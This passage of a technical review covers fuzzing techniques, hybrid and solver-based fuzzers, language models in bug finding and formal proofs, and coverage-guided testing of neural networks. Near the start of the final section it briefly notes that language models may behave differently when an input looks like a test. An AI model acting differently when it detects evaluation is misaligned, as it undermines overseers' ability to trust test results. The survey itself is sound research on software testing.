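A fuzzer can pass many hard branches without a solver, including the parser's tag check. At such a branch, the program compares part of the input with the required value, so a fuzzer that records the comparison can copy that value into its next input. This works less well when the program transforms the input before comparing it. A solver can still help there, but few experiments have tested how much a solver adds to a fuzzer that already uses faster techniques like this one.

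### Dictionaries and split comparisons

The simplest substitute is a dictionary, a list of strings that the user expects the program to look for. The fuzzer writes them into its inputs at random positions. Suppose again that the parser's tag is 1,145,258,561, which a file stores as the bytes 65, 66, 67 and 68, or "ABCD" in text. Four bytes fit into a 36-byte input at 33 positions, so a fuzzer that overwrites a random position with "ABCD" needs about 33 tries to pass the check. A dictionary doesn't slow the runs, but somebody has to know the tag. It also can't hold a value that changes from file to file, such as a checksum.

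Comparison splitting works without that knowledge. Fioraldi and colleagues describe laf-intel, a set of compiler add-ons that split each 16-, 32- or 64-bit comparison into a chain of one-byte comparisons. The parser then checks its tag one byte at a time, and the fuzzer passes the check in the 37 seconds calculated earlier instead of thousands of years. The drawbacks are that every run executes some extra code and the program has more edges, so the fuzzer keeps more seeds.

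laf-intel needs the source code, and it splits string comparisons only in functions it recognises. The archive tool `ar` checks the start of a file with `strncmp`, which laf-intel didn't cover, and Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, blame this for its poor results on that program. Checksums are a bigger problem. A fuzzer could find the right checksum for one file byte by byte, but the next change to the file's contents would make it wrong again.

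### Copying the answer into the input

RedQueen, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues built, relies on the fact that programs often compare input bytes almost unchanged. If the seed is 36 bytes with the value 200, it gets past the parser's tag check like this:

1. It runs the seed once with a breakpoint on every comparison. At the tag check, it records the numbers 3,368,601,800 and 1,145,258,561.
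2. The first number is stored as 200, 200, 200, 200, which also occurs in the input. RedQueen guesses that it came from there and makes a rule to replace those four bytes with 65, 66, 67, 68.
3. The pattern occurs at 33 positions. To narrow them down, RedQueen replaces as much of the seed as it can with random bytes without changing the coverage, and records the comparison again. The new pattern almost certainly occurs only at the front.
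4. It applies the rule there and runs the result, which passes the check.

RedQueen also tries the recorded value plus one and minus one, because the recorded values don't show which kind of comparison the program is making. For a tail byte, it would record 200 and 128. Copying 128 into the input leaves the branch unchanged, but copying 127 flips it. RedQueen tries several encodings too, such as reversed byte order and decimal digits.

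The breakpoints often make a run 50 or more times slower, and the randomising step typically takes a few hundred runs. But RedQueen does this only once per seed and then makes many mutants at normal speed, so the overall slowdown is small. AFL++ has its own version, CmpLog, which logs the compared values in a shared table instead of stopping at breakpoints. It also rejects random bytes that make the program more than twice as slow, which can happen when they land in a size field.

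RedQueen can also handle many checksums. It looks for comparisons where one side appears in the input, neither side is a constant, and the values change when it randomises the input. It patches the program so that these comparisons always succeed, then fuzzes the patched version. Before keeping a new input, RedQueen copies the correct checksums into it and runs the original program on the result. If this fails, RedQueen discards the input and removes the patch. Driller had no such repair step, so checksums could block it.

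Aschermann and colleagues tested this on a small PNG library, with 15 one-hour runs per configuration. RedQueen, which is based on the fuzzer kAFL, covered as much code as kAFL did with a hand-made dictionary and the checksum tests removed. On the unmodified library, kAFL made little progress even with the dictionary.

Copying fails when the compared value no longer resembles the input, as happens with compression and with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. It also fails when a program uses a string from the input to look up a number in a table and then compares the number. Aschermann and colleagues suspect that compression and table lookups are hard for concolic engines too. In *FuzzRDUCC*, Feng, Singer and Marnerides (2025) criticise CmpLog for relying on a fixed list of comparison functions. RedQueen avoids such a list by inspecting every function call whose first two arguments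 point to memory, so it also inspects many calls that compare nothing.

RedQueen reached the highest median coverage on all eight GNU binutils programs tested, in five ten-hour runs. It was compared with KLEE, AFLFast and laf-intel, among others, but not with any hybrid fuzzer. RedQueen also found 2,263 of the 2,265 listed bugs in LAVA-M, plus 337 that the benchmark's makers had been unable to trigger. QSYM, which uses a solver, had found 1,368.

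This is better evidence about LAVA-M than about solvers. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) used 733,000 CPU-hours to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs, and found that coverage-guided fuzzers could find LAVA's bugs with dictionaries or split comparisons. It also found combining symbolic execution with fuzzing highly effective. But it found that planted bugs tend to be on a program's main path, which skews any comparison based on them.

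### Taint tracking and gradient descent

RedQueen guesses which input bytes a comparison depends on, whereas taint tracking determines this by labelling each value in the running program with the input bytes it came from. At the parser's tag check, the label lists the first four bytes. *VUzzer*, by Rawat, Jain and colleagues, uses these labels to decide where to mutate the input and what value to write there.

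VUzzer needs far fewer inputs than AFL. On the MP3 player mpg321, it found 300 unique crashes with 23,000 inputs, while AFL found 19 with 883,000. But this comparison doesn't measure time, and VUzzer tracks taint on every input, which is slow. Many "unique" crashes can also come from one bug.

Aschermann and colleagues found that VUzzer reached very few new blocks in binutils. They asked VUzzer's developers, who got similar results. VUzzer assumes that a program has one valid input format, but most binutils programs read many. Its taint tracker also couldn't handle floating-point instructions.

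Chen and Chen (2018), in *Angora*, track taint only once per seed and then search for the right value by gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks. Angora turns each branch condition into a distance that it tries to reduce. For the tag check, the distance is

f(x) = |x − 1,145,258,561|

where x is the number in the first four bytes. Angora runs the program with x and with x + 1, sees whether f rises or falls, and moves x in the direction that makes f smaller. If a search like this doubles its step each time and starts again from 1 when it overshoots, it gets from the seed of 200s to the tag in a couple of hundred runs. Angora's runs were between 1% and 37% slower than AFL's, depending on the program.

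Gradient descent can also handle arithmetic that copying can't, because the compared value doesn't have to appear in the input. Chen and Chen give the example i² − 2j > 0, where i and j are numbers in the file. They also point out that a complicated approximation of a logarithm would be very hard for a solver but easy for Angora, which works as long as f goes steadily up or down.

To compare methods, they gave Angora the same inputs from AFL and ran it for two hours with each of three strategies. These are the shares of branch conditions it solved on four of their eight programs:

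| Program | Random mutation | VUzzer's copying plus random mutation | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| xmlwf (XML) | 77.4% | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| file | 63.5% | 76.0% | 87.1% |
| objdump | 47.0% | 54.9% | 56.3% |
| readpng (PNG) | 19.9% | 23.7% | 24.5% |

The gain over copying was large on the first two programs and tiny on readpng, probably because PNG files are full of checksums and compressed data. A good hash changes unpredictably when any input byte changes, so the slope of f gives no useful direction. Angora can also get stuck at a local minimum, where the condition isn't met but every small change makes f larger. It then restarts from a random value.

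### What a solver still adds

A solver can handle several conditions at once. Suppose a program continues only if the product of two input bytes is 221, then checks whether their sum is 30. Copying the expected values into the input doesn't help, because the program doesn't compare the bytes themselves. Gradient descent may satisfy the first condition with 1 and 221, whose sum is 222. If Angora then changes either byte by one, the product is wrong and the program never reaches the second check, so Angora can't measure a slope there. Given both conditions, a solver returns 13 and 17.

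A solver can also look for errors that don't depend on any comparison in the program, such as the division by zero in GitHub's web server example. The techniques in RedQueen and Angora don't help there, because RedQueen copies values from comparisons and Angora solves branch conditions.

A solver is therefore most useful for conditions that are too complex for copying or gradient descent but simple enough to express as a manageable formula. Such conditions occur in real programs, as the bug QSYM found in ffmpeg shows. Aschermann and colleagues recommend trying the method that needs less computation first and leaving the remaining branches to heavier tools. This is Driller's strategy with a better fuzzer, which leaves less work for the solver.

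The two approaches have also started to merge. Dresel and colleagues describe JIGSAW, which collects conditions as a concolic engine does but compiles them to machine code and solves them with Angora's gradient descent. JIGSAW can then try a value by evaluating a small formula instead of running the whole program.

### Hybrids against stronger fuzzers

Researchers usually make such comparisons on FuzzBench, which runs fuzzers on about 20 real programs from OSS-Fuzz. Experiments usually last about a day, with each run repeated 10 to 20 times. A fuzzer's score on a program is its median coverage as a percentage of the best median any fuzzer reached, and its overall score is the average across programs.

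In FuzzBench's *hybrid_all report*, JIGSAW scored highest, with 98.4. Fuzzolic, another hybrid, scored 95.6, followed by AFL++ with 95.1, SymQEMU with 94.5, SymCC with 93.8 and plain AFL with 89.1. AFL++ scored six points higher than AFL without a solver, and the best hybrid scored about three points higher than AFL++. However, these scores show what a solver adds to operand copying only if AFL++ ran with CmpLog, which is optional.

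CmpLog alone can make a large difference. In Fioraldi and colleagues' FuzzBench runs, only the configurations with CmpLog reached code deep in libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. CmpLog had almost no effect on libxml2. A hybrid that beat plain AFL++ on libpcap might therefore just be doing what CmpLog does.

The choice of concolic engine may matter little. Sydr-Fuzz has published results for two engines, Sydr and SymQEMU, each paired with AFL++ for ten 23-hour trials. Their average coverage was 1,193.1 and 1,193.2 on one program, and 457.7 and 458.9 on another.

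Dresel and colleagues ran a longer, 96-hour test of their solver-based engine, SymCTS, without a fuzzer. AFL++ and two hybrids beat it on most FuzzBench programs. But SymCTS stayed ahead of AFL++ throughout on the colour-management library lcms. It also overtook all the others on the networking software OpenThread, but only after about 80 hours, so a 24-hour test would have missed this.

### How good are these experiments?

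Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) set the usual standards for fuzzing experiments in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. They examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in every one. Because fuzzing is random, one lucky run can make a tool look good, so they recommend many repetitions with a statistical test. They also recommend runs of at least 24 hours, a range of programs and several sets of seeds, including an empty one. Where possible, they recommend counting known bugs, since coverage is only a proxy for finding bugs and "unique crashes" can count one bug many times.

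Here is how some of the main tests compare:

| Test | Programs | Hours | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCC and QSYM, each with AFL | 3 | 24 | 30 |
| SymQEMU with AFL, on FuzzBench | 21 | 24 | 15 |
| SymCTS and SymCC, both without a fuzzer | 19 | 24 | 3 |
| RedQueen, on binutils | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Angora and AFL | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The SymCC and SymQEMU tests come closest to the standards, but both mainly measure coverage. SymCC's test also covers few programs, and SymQEMU's result was mixed. The SymCTS test controls best for seeds, using three different sets, but it has only three repetitions. The tests of RedQueen and Angora, the fuzzers without solvers, don't meet the standards either, because their runs were too short.

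Magma, a bug-counting benchmark maintained by the research group HexHive, uses real programs with known real bugs and records when each fuzzer first reaches and first triggers each bug. In a sample report, SymCC with AFL triggered four of the bugs within about a minute each, but the five fuzzers without a solver also triggered all four within three minutes. These bugs are too easy to show what a solver adds. A better test would use harder bugs and give a hybrid and AFL++ with CmpLog the same number of processor cores.

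### Can average coverage hide important bugs?

Developers of solver-based tools can object that average coverage hides the few cases where a solver matters most. Suppose a program has 5,000 reachable edges, and a critical bug sits behind a hard branch with only ten edges beyond it. A tool that passes the branch raises coverage by 0.2 percentage points on that program and by 0.01 points on a 20-program average, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

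Dresel and colleagues go further and argue that edge coverage can stop a tool from reaching such bugs at all. They imagine a program that reads 32-bit and 64-bit files, with a bug at the very end that only a 64-bit file triggers. Both kinds of file go through the same header checks, so if a 32-bit file passes them first, a 64-bit file that gets equally far covers no new edges. The fuzzer discards the 64-bit file and can't build on it to reach the bug. Hybrids have this problem too, because they usually use the fuzzer's coverage to choose which of the solver's inputs to keep.

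SymCTS therefore records pairs of branches. For each pair, it stores the smallest and largest number of times the second branch ran in any input that also took the first, and it keeps any input that changes either number. A 64-bit file then counts as new at each shared check. Recording pairs raised SymCTS's median coverage by about 10% across the 19 programs when it started from seeds with no useful content. The table of pairs grows with the square of the number of branches, which is practical for a slow engine but probably not for a fast fuzzer.

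The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that solvers find more of these bugs. SymCTS's main results are also coverage figures, and a fuzzer can find a rare bug that a solver misses. The best evidence for solvers here is individual discoveries, such as the two serious vulnerabilities that SymCC found in OpenJPEG after OSS-Fuzz had missed them.

### Why production services mostly do without solvers

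Solver-based tools such as SAGE and Mayhem have had some industrial use, but OSS-Fuzz, the largest free fuzzing service, relies on three fuzzers, none of which is a concolic engine.

In *Klee in FuzzBench*, Simon, Sprabery and Metzman (2021) of Google's FuzzBench team report that, after a few weeks of on-and-off effort, they got KLEE to work with fewer than ten of roughly 20 programs. KLEE didn't support some floating-point and vector instructions, threads or assembly code. A program's linked libraries often had to go through KLEE's compiler too, and KLEE didn't reliably stay within its memory limit.

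On the programs that worked, they ran KLEE and AFL++ ten times for 12 hours, without seeds or dictionaries. AFL++ generally covered two to three times as much code, including everything KLEE covered. The exception was the web-font library woff2, where KLEE reached about 1,000 lines and AFL++ got stuck at about 80. Adding seeds improved AFL++'s results but hardly changed KLEE's.

Simon and colleagues listed these engineering problems as obstacles to industrial use, along with path explosion and the fact that fuzzers are easier to use. KLEE also stopped reaching new code after a few hours. Some of these problems are specific to KLEE, since engines like SymCC run the program natively.

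Simon and colleagues still saw a possible role for symbolic execution in OSS-Fuzz. The service fuzzes all year round, but each day after the first adds little coverage. They suggested aiming symbolic execution at the small pieces of code that the fuzzers hadn't reached, and offered researchers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 or more to help make it practical.

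## What changes when a language model does the reasoning?

Language models can now do some of the reasoning that hybrid fuzzers leave to a constraint solver, and some that solvers handle badly. The models are often wrong, but a fuzzer can run any input they propose and discard it if nothing new happens, as AFL does with QSYM's inputs. In the largest public contest so far, a plain fuzzer could find about half of the planted bugs, and language models probably account for most of the other bugs the contestants found. In 2026, language models also began to write proofs about ordinary software on a large scale.

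A language model can do four jobs in bug finding: writing harnesses and seeds, filling in for the solver or for missing models of library functions, choosing where to search, and reading the code to propose a bug that a test then confirms. Several examples below come from ATLANTIS, the system that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025.

### Writing seeds

One module of *ATLANTIS* uses a model to work out the input format:

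1. The model reads the harness and infers what kind of input it expects.
2. It writes the format down in Testlang, a notation for describing inputs.
3. The fuzzer generates and mutates inputs that fit the description.
4. It runs them and keeps those that reach new code.

For the parser from the first section, the description would be the tag followed by 32 arbitrary bytes. About one in 286 such inputs triggers the overrun, so one correct description would replace the solver's query.

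*SoK* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026), a study of the contest, found that the teams had their models write Python scripts that produce inputs, instead of writing the inputs directly. A script can call a standard library to compress data or compute a checksum, which a model can't do reliably by itself. The fuzzer can also run the same script many times without querying the model again.

The Testlang module produced eight of the 118 crashing inputs that ATLANTIS verified in the final. A simpler module, in which a model suggested dictionary entries for each function, produced none. The contest is poor evidence about harness writing, because the organisers supplied the harnesses for every scored challenge.

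### Filling in for the solver

SymCC has built-in models for only about 30 functions of the C standard library, so it loses track of input data that passes through others, such as `recv`, which reads data from a network. The ATLANTIS team used a language model to fill such gaps before the contest:

1. Run the program symbolically, twice on the input "AAAA" and once on "BBBB".
2. Compare the conditions. If one contains the fixed number 65 (the code for A) in the first two runs and 66 (the code for B) in the third, the number must come from the input, and some function has hidden the connection. If the two runs on "AAAA" also differ, ignore the condition, because the cause is probably something like a random memory address.
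3. Show the model which functions were involved and where the number appeared, and ask for Python code that describes what the functions do.
4. Repeat the comparison with that code in place. Keep it if the fixed number is gone. Otherwise, a person has to look at the function.

The last step wouldn't catch every mistake in the language model's code, but the fuzzer runs all the resulting inputs, so a mistake mostly wastes time. KLEE's developers had to write their system-call models by hand.

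The gain in the contest was small, with ATLANTIS's main hybrid fuzzer producing two of the 118 crashing inputs. Some of the team's work on the fuzzer was also much more mundane. SymCC had failed to compile 161 of 411 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, and the team reduced the number of failures to two.

Liang, Chen and Ochiai (2026), in *NeuroSCA*, use a model to shorten the formulas that a solver can't handle. Their tool tests smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A path constraint there often includes many conditions, such as checks on the time, that have little to do with the branch the tool wants to flip. NeuroSCA deals with them like this:

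1. Give the solver the full formula for one or two seconds. If it answers, don't call the model.
2. Otherwise, keep the conditions that the branch clearly depends on, and ask the model to pick a few important ones from the rest.
3. Solve the shortened formula.
4. Run the contract on the solution. If the run leaves the intended path, add back the condition it broke first and solve again.

QSYM's optimistic solving also drops conditions, but it always keeps only the last one and never adds any back. If the model chooses badly, NeuroSCA may rebuild the full formula or stop after a set number of attempts.

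On the six contracts that Liang and colleagues report in detail, the solver alone found 32 bugs and NeuroSCA found 37. Calling the model on every path reduced the total to 22, because the tool spent its time shortening formulas that were already easy to solve. Two of NeuroSCA's five extra bugs were in a contract written as a stress test, and each result comes from a single 30-minute run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The loss from calling the model on every path is larger and appears on five of the six contracts.

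### Choosing where to search

In ATLANTIS, a model also marks lines of code that may contain a bug, along with the key lines that a run must pass through to reach them. The fuzzer scores each seed by the marked lines it covers. Half the time, it picks the next seed at random, weighted by these scores. A quarter of the time, it picks any seed that covers at least one key line, and for the remaining quarter it picks from all seeds equally, regardless of the model's marks.

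Picking some seeds at random limits the damage if the model has marked the wrong lines. SAVIOR, the hybrid fuzzer that favours seeds near suspicious operations, used fixed compiler rules to label those operations. A model can also flag code that looks wrong only in the context of a particular program. ATLANTIS's published breakdown doesn't separate the effect of this seed selection from that of the rest of the fuzzing.

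### Reading the code

The part of ATLANTIS that uses language models most is an agent that reads the code. It maps which functions the harness can reach, lists likely bugs in them, and writes inputs or scripts to trigger each one. ATLANTIS then runs the inputs to see which crash the program. The agent produced seven of the 118 verified crashes.

Newer models need fewer supporting tools. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Anthropic says the model looks at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody fixed, spots patterns that tend to cause problems, or understands a piece of code well enough to tell which input would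 break it.

VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's team focused on memory corruption because crashes and AddressSanitizer can confirm such bugs objectively. Claude removed duplicates and re-ranked its findings before people checked them.

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic reports that security researchers, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. That is a low false-alarm rate for a method that can make things up. But checking and fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

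Maintainers also get reports that nobody has checked so carefully. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of the AI Cyber Challenge, calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges. Each challenge was a real open-source project in C or Java, usually with planted bugs. To get credit for a bug, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

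Teams in the final of DARPA's AIxCC found 54 planted bugs and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports these as 77% and 61% of 70 bugs, while DARPA's written announcement gives 86% and 68%, which are the same counts out of 63. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 bugs, after leaving out five unscored challenges that had no harness. The other seven bugs were probably in those challenges. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted bugs and patched 25%.

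The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at $152, but finding a bug cost more. A "task" could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, and found 72 distinct bugs by DARPA's count. That is about $5,000 per bug, excluding the cost of building the systems. Team Atlanta, which built ATLANTIS, spent $103,300 and found 43 of the planted bugs, or about $2,400 each. These are still modest sums for finding and often fixing a security bug.

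Team Atlanta also published a breakdown of where its 118 verified crashing inputs came from. Some of these inputs trigger the same bug.

| Part of ATLANTIS | Crashing inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer supplied with the challenge | 58 | 49.2% |
| C module (several fuzzers, with seeds from language models) | 18 | 15.3% |
| Java module (fuzzing, concolic execution and language models) | 15 | 12.7% |
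| Starting seeds | 9 | 7.6% |
| Input formats written by a language model | 8 | 6.8% |
| Code-reading agent | 7 | 5.9% |
| Main hybrid fuzzer (concolic execution) | 2 | 1.7% |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.8% |

The table credits only the part that produced the final input, though a fuzzer may have needed a model's seed to get near the bug. Mayhem's split between fuzzing and symbolic execution has the same problem. Unstable servers also cut off some of the logs.

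Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the fuzzer's share directly. They ran a plain parallel fuzzer on the harnesses known to reach planted bugs, three times for up to six hours each, with 16 cores per harness. It found 34 of the 63 bugs. The result depended heavily on the language:

| | Planted bugs | Found by the plain fuzzer | Missed by the fuzzer but found by a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
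| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |

They credit language models with most of the 22 bugs in the last column. Nearly every team's system beat the plain fuzzer on some bugs, although few teams had improved their fuzzing in other ways. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to parallel fuzzing and still found several bugs that the fuzzer missed. But 15 of the 22 bugs were in challenges where the systems were given a recent code change and had to find bugs in it, which is a large hint about where to look.

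The 34 bugs are not a reliable estimate of how many real bugs fuzzing can find. The organisers made many of the C bugs easy to find so that they could test patching. Several Java bugs were time-outs or memory exhaustion, which fuzzers are poorly suited to finding.

The teams' totals show the same split between languages. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis. It spent $1,100 on language models and found 41 planted bugs, two fewer than Team Atlanta, which spent $29,400 on them. Theori, whose system was built around language-model agents, scored highest for finding Java bugs.

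Reliability mattered at least as much as technique. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that applying the basic methods reliably would have been enough to finish in the top three.

### Has reasoning overtaken search?

A language model is cheap compared with an engineer who writes models of system calls, but expensive compared with mutation. Team Atlanta made 696,500 queries at about 4 cents each, and its budget plan implies a price of roughly 7 cents per hour for one processor core. A query therefore cost about as much as half an hour of fuzzing on one core, or about two million runs at 1,000 runs a second.

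By Böhme and Paul's reasoning, a query is worth making only if it saves more than about two million runs. A query that gets past the parser's tag check easily saves that many, but one about any of the 32 tail branches isn't worth making because a fuzzer flips those in a few dozen runs. NeuroSCA's poor results when it called the model on every path fit this pattern. The old advice to search first and reason where the search gets stuck therefore still holds, at least at 2025 prices.

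Language models widen the range of obstacles that reasoning can get past. Zhang and colleagues list planted bugs behind compressed data, URL encoding and complicated text patterns that the teams' systems reached but the plain fuzzer didn't. Compression defeats both solvers and operand copying, but a model can recognise the format and write a script that compresses the right data, without working backwards through the decompression code.

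No system found either of two bugs in the data-transfer tool curl that required a chain of bit operations or encryption. The models kept making calculation errors, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having other tools check the calculations.

When a model proposes an input that should crash a program, running the input is a good check. ATLANTIS generated 1,003 candidate inputs in the final, and the 885 that failed verification used little more than computer time. But if a model reads a function and overlooks the bug, there is no input to run, so even a large number of confirmed crashes doesn't show that the model has found most of the bugs.

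Execution is also a weak check when a failure doesn't look like a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause anything a sanitizer can detect. It tested four ways of using language models, and the simplest worked best.

Patches can also pass automated checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents a crashing input for each planted bug and asked for a fix. They then checked automatically whether the patched program compiled, no longer crashed on that input and passed its functional tests. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom and left the bug in place, while others changed what the program did.

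The contest results are also dated, because the systems ran in mid-2025 and the Claude models that found thousands of vulnerabilities in 2026 are much stronger. Having models read code may already deserve a larger share of the budget than the results suggest, especially to find bugs that fuzzers have missed for years.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A language model can also write a proof, and a small program called a proof checker can then verify every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, since "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the model can try again. A fuzzer checks a model's proposal in much the same way, but a successful run shows only what happens on one input, while a proof can cover every input.

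Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, from a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so they already had harnesses. The team automatically turned these harnesses into formal specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs.

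The proofs cover 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, the theorem is roughly that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The theorem covers single-threaded runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs, so the theorem applies to the fixed version.

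Using SAGE, Christakis and Godefroid could complete their proof for the ANI parser only for files of up to 110 bytes. A limit of 64 MB is about 600,000 times higher, and no tool could explore the paths one by one at that size.

A proof can avoid this with an invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop goes round. Suppose the parser handles its tail in a loop and the developers have enlarged the buffer to 32 bytes. The invariant is that after i tail bytes, the parser has copied at most i of them:

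n ≤ i

This holds at the start, when both are zero. Each pass adds one to i and at most one to n, so it continues to hold. Before the last byte, i is 31, so n is at most 31 and the write lands inside the buffer. The argument takes a few lines, without enumerating the 2^32 paths. It also works for a tail of 64 million bytes if the buffer is equally long.

Experts used to spend years finding invariants for real code and working through the details. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

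The proof attempts also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. A proof can't succeed where the program is wrong, so a stuck proof is a sign of where to look for bugs. These libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, so this is some of the strongest evidence so far that reasoning can find bugs that years of fuzzing miss.

However, the guarantee covers only the code that a harness calls, so a proof for GStreamer's two old harnesses would have left most of its code unexamined. It also applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most servers and laptops have x86 or ARM processors. The same source code compiled for another processor is probably safe too, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

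Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a first step towards closing the second gap. Experts working with frontier language models produced a machine-checked proof that covers one complete Linux program, compiled for x86, from start to finish. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler.

The larger gap is between not crashing and doing the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof shows only that a model of the program meets a particular specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing the model and writing the specification. This difficulty was largely absent for the 123 libraries, because "doesn't crash" means the same for every program and the harnesses already existed. Claude did go further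 with the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, proving that it follows the published standard for the format. Few programs have a standard that precise, so for most, someone would have to write the specification first.

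## Does the fuzzing recipe work on neural networks?

Fuzzing worked on parsers because runs took about a millisecond, a crash clearly signaled failure, edge coverage showed when an input had done something new, and a failing input usually failed again. Small image classifiers nearly meet all four conditions, although gradients have turned out to be a better guide there than coverage. Language models and the agents built on them fall short on all four. Unlike parsers, they may also behave differently when an input looks like a test.

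### Coverage without branches

A neural network is mostly a series of matrix multiplications. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier neurons, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, called its activation. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out that many of the code's branches depend on the size of the matrices, not on the input. Two very different images can therefore follow the same edges, and AFL would discard the second. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input covered 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested.

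Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test input. TensorFuzz treats an input's activations as a point in space and keeps the input if that point is more than a distance L from the nearest earlier one.

Suppose a network has four hidden neurons, the threshold is 0 and L is 1:

| Input | Activations | Neuron coverage so far | Distance to nearest kept input | TensorFuzz |
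|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2/4 | none yet | keeps it |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 3/4 | 3.74 | keeps it |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 1.73 | keeps it |
| D | 3, 0, 1.5, 0 | 3/4 | 0.5 | discards it |

Input C activates the first two neurons together for the first time. Neuron coverage doesn't count this as new, much as AFL doesn't count new combinations of branches in the parser's tail. Neuron coverage also approaches its maximum quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random images gave close to 100% neuron coverage on a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

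The TensorFuzz paper tested its fuzzer on small digit-reading networks. One network deliberately included an unsafe calculation that could return NaN ("not a number"), an error value. No image in the dataset produced a NaN, and neither did random search in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. TensorFuzz produced one in all ten of its runs. The paper also cut a network's numbers from 32 bits to 16, a common way to save computation, and looked for images on which the two versions disagreed. They agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a similar image on which they disagreed, while random search found none with the same number of mutations.

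### Does higher coverage find more faults?

These experiments show that a guided search can beat a blind one on a small network, but not that a set of tests with higher coverage finds more faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this directly. They took two standard algorithms that make small changes to an image until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With different settings and eight networks, they generated 2,095 sets of test images. They then checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better in three ways, with 64 results for each:

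| Property of the test images | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| They look natural | 1 | 44 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Some of this is unsurprising, because an algorithm that also has to raise coverage has less freedom to fool the network. AFL avoids that trade-off because it uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep. The study is therefore stronger evidence against trying to maximize coverage than against using it to select inputs, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't claim that coverage is useless. Their measure of neuron coverage also depends on an arbitrary threshold. In one of their examples, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 cuts the same network's coverage from 4/6 to 1/6.

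Other work also raises doubts about the value of coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from searching for images that fool the network rather than from high coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared a coverage-guided tool with projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the two algorithms that Harel-Canada and colleagues used. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the coverage-guided tool was less effective than PGD.

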